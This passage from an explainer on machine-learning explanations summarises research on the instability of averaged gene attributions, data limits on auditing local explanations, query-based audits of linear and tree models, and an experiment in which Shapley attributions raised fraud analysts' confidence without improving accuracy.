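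*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) tests how far this happens in cancer research, where scientists often average explanations over many models and report the top genes. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regression models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, combining 100 divisions of the data with 100 strengths of regularisation. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. Models with strong and weak penalties differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest. Logistic regression is additive on the log-odds scale, so for Shapley values these differences came from the models, not from how the method divides interactions between genes.

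Bensmail then simulated researchers who each average the explanations over a range of penalties and report the top 50 genes as a panel. On average, a panel shared 41 genes with its closest single model under LIME and 42 under Shapley values. The closest model depended mostly on where the researcher centred the range. For 43 of the 50 simulated researchers, the panel combined the genes typical of strong and weak penalties more fully than any model they had averaged. One gene, HMGCS2, was in the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 divisions of the data, but in none of the 50 simulated reports.

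The mismatch was larger when Bensmail rebuilt a published workflow and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. The closest refit contained only 23 of the 50 genes on the averaged panel, and no gene on the panel appeared in all 20 refits. The cut-off at 50 exaggerates some of these differences, because a gene that slips from 50th to 51st place counts as missing, but it is unlikely to explain 27 missing genes. Bensmail also rescales each model's explanation before averaging, so the averages no longer sum to a model's output. An auditor who averages explanations over models should report how closely the average matches the deployed model's explanation.

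### What outsiders can check

Anyone with the attributions, the model's outputs and the reference output can check the total by addition. But the equal-split rule would pass this check for every applicant, as would any other wrong split with the right sum, so attributions that pass can still mislead.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how much data outsiders would need to check explanations more thoroughly. In their set-up, an explanation is a region around a person and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model's decisions there. The auditor receives a random sample of people with their decisions and explanations, and cannot make further queries. An explanation is bad if its rule is wrong for at least a fraction γ of the people in its region. The auditor has to estimate the proportion of bad explanations.

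To judge one explanation, the auditor needs other people who fall in its region. The crucial quantity is therefore λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. For any auditor, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of people is at most

c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where ε is the larger of two error tolerances, one for the threshold γ (ε₁) and one for the estimated proportion (ε₂), and c₀ and c₁ are constants. They also describe an auditor who succeeds with about

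1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

people, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Both bounds grow roughly as 1/λ. If every region contains at least 1 per cent of the population, and γ and ε₁ are both 0.1, the second formula gives about a million people.

Regions can be far smaller than that when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the middle sphere belongs to a different class from the other two. Any linear rule that applies within a ball around a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion.

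Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users in such settings cannot verify the explanations by pooling them with their decisions, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Their framework does not cover Shapley values, which come with neither a region nor a local rule, so the bounds do not prove that Shapley attributions are equally hard to check. However, outsiders who see only real applicants' scores cannot recompute Shapley attributions, because they lack the model's outputs for mixed inputs.

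The results of Yadav and colleagues look much more favourable because their auditor chooses the queries, knows what type of model it is, trusts the answers and wants to know only whether the model uses a particular feature. For a linear classifier, one query is enough if the explanation is a counterfactual, meaning the nearest input that gets the opposite decision. The shortest route to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the change in each feature is proportional to that feature's weight. Suppose a rule weights late payments at 3, credit use at 4 and years in the job at 0. The nearest approved applicant then differs from a refused one in late payments and credit use, in the ratio 3 to 4, but not in years in the job.

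Other types of explanation help less. An anchor gives a range for each feature, and all inputs within those ranges get the same decision. In the worst case, anchors reveal no more about a linear classifier than its decisions do, though typical anchors more than halved the number of queries on the Adult data. For a decision tree, the explanation is the applicant's path through it, and the worst-case number of queries grows with the number of branching points and endpoints. But on a credit dataset, a tree with 1,030 branching points and endpoints took an average of 54 queries, while random testing took 905.

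These savings depend on truthful answers. If the company answers every query from a different model, Yadav and colleagues see no way for the auditor to detect it, and suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party to answer the queries. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may not be, the auditor can test the explanations, but this can take more queries than ignoring them. Checking an anchor's stated accuracy to within Δ takes a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ², whereas random testing for a feature that matters in a proportion Δ of pairs takes a number proportional to 1/Δ. At Δ = 0.01, the first number is about a hundred times the second. An auditor who distrusts the explanations should therefore use the queries to test the model's decisions.

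*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* goes further, stating that after-the-fact explanations cannot certify that a model reasons the same way about all groups. Its argument is about what observational data can establish without causal assumptions, not what an auditor can learn by changing inputs and rerunning the model.

### How analysts respond to attributions

Attributions can also affect the judgement of the people who read them. In an experiment reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. They saw a model's score either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley attributions, in random order and without knowing which version. For each case they decided whether there was a risk and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

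No version reliably improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, observational attributions multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 0.99. The standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.4, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Observational attributions multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58. The factor was 1.55 for a version that compares each case with counterfactual inputs and 1.49 for one that uses the average case as its reference. For interventional attributions it was 1.11, which was not statistically significant.

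The analysts judged single cases, and auditors who read population averages might respond differently. But all eight versions produced attributions that summed exactly to the model's output, and the software was least accurate at approximating the two that raised confidence most. Its top feature matched that of the slower reference calculation 63 per cent of the time for observational attributions and 53 per cent for the counterfactual version.
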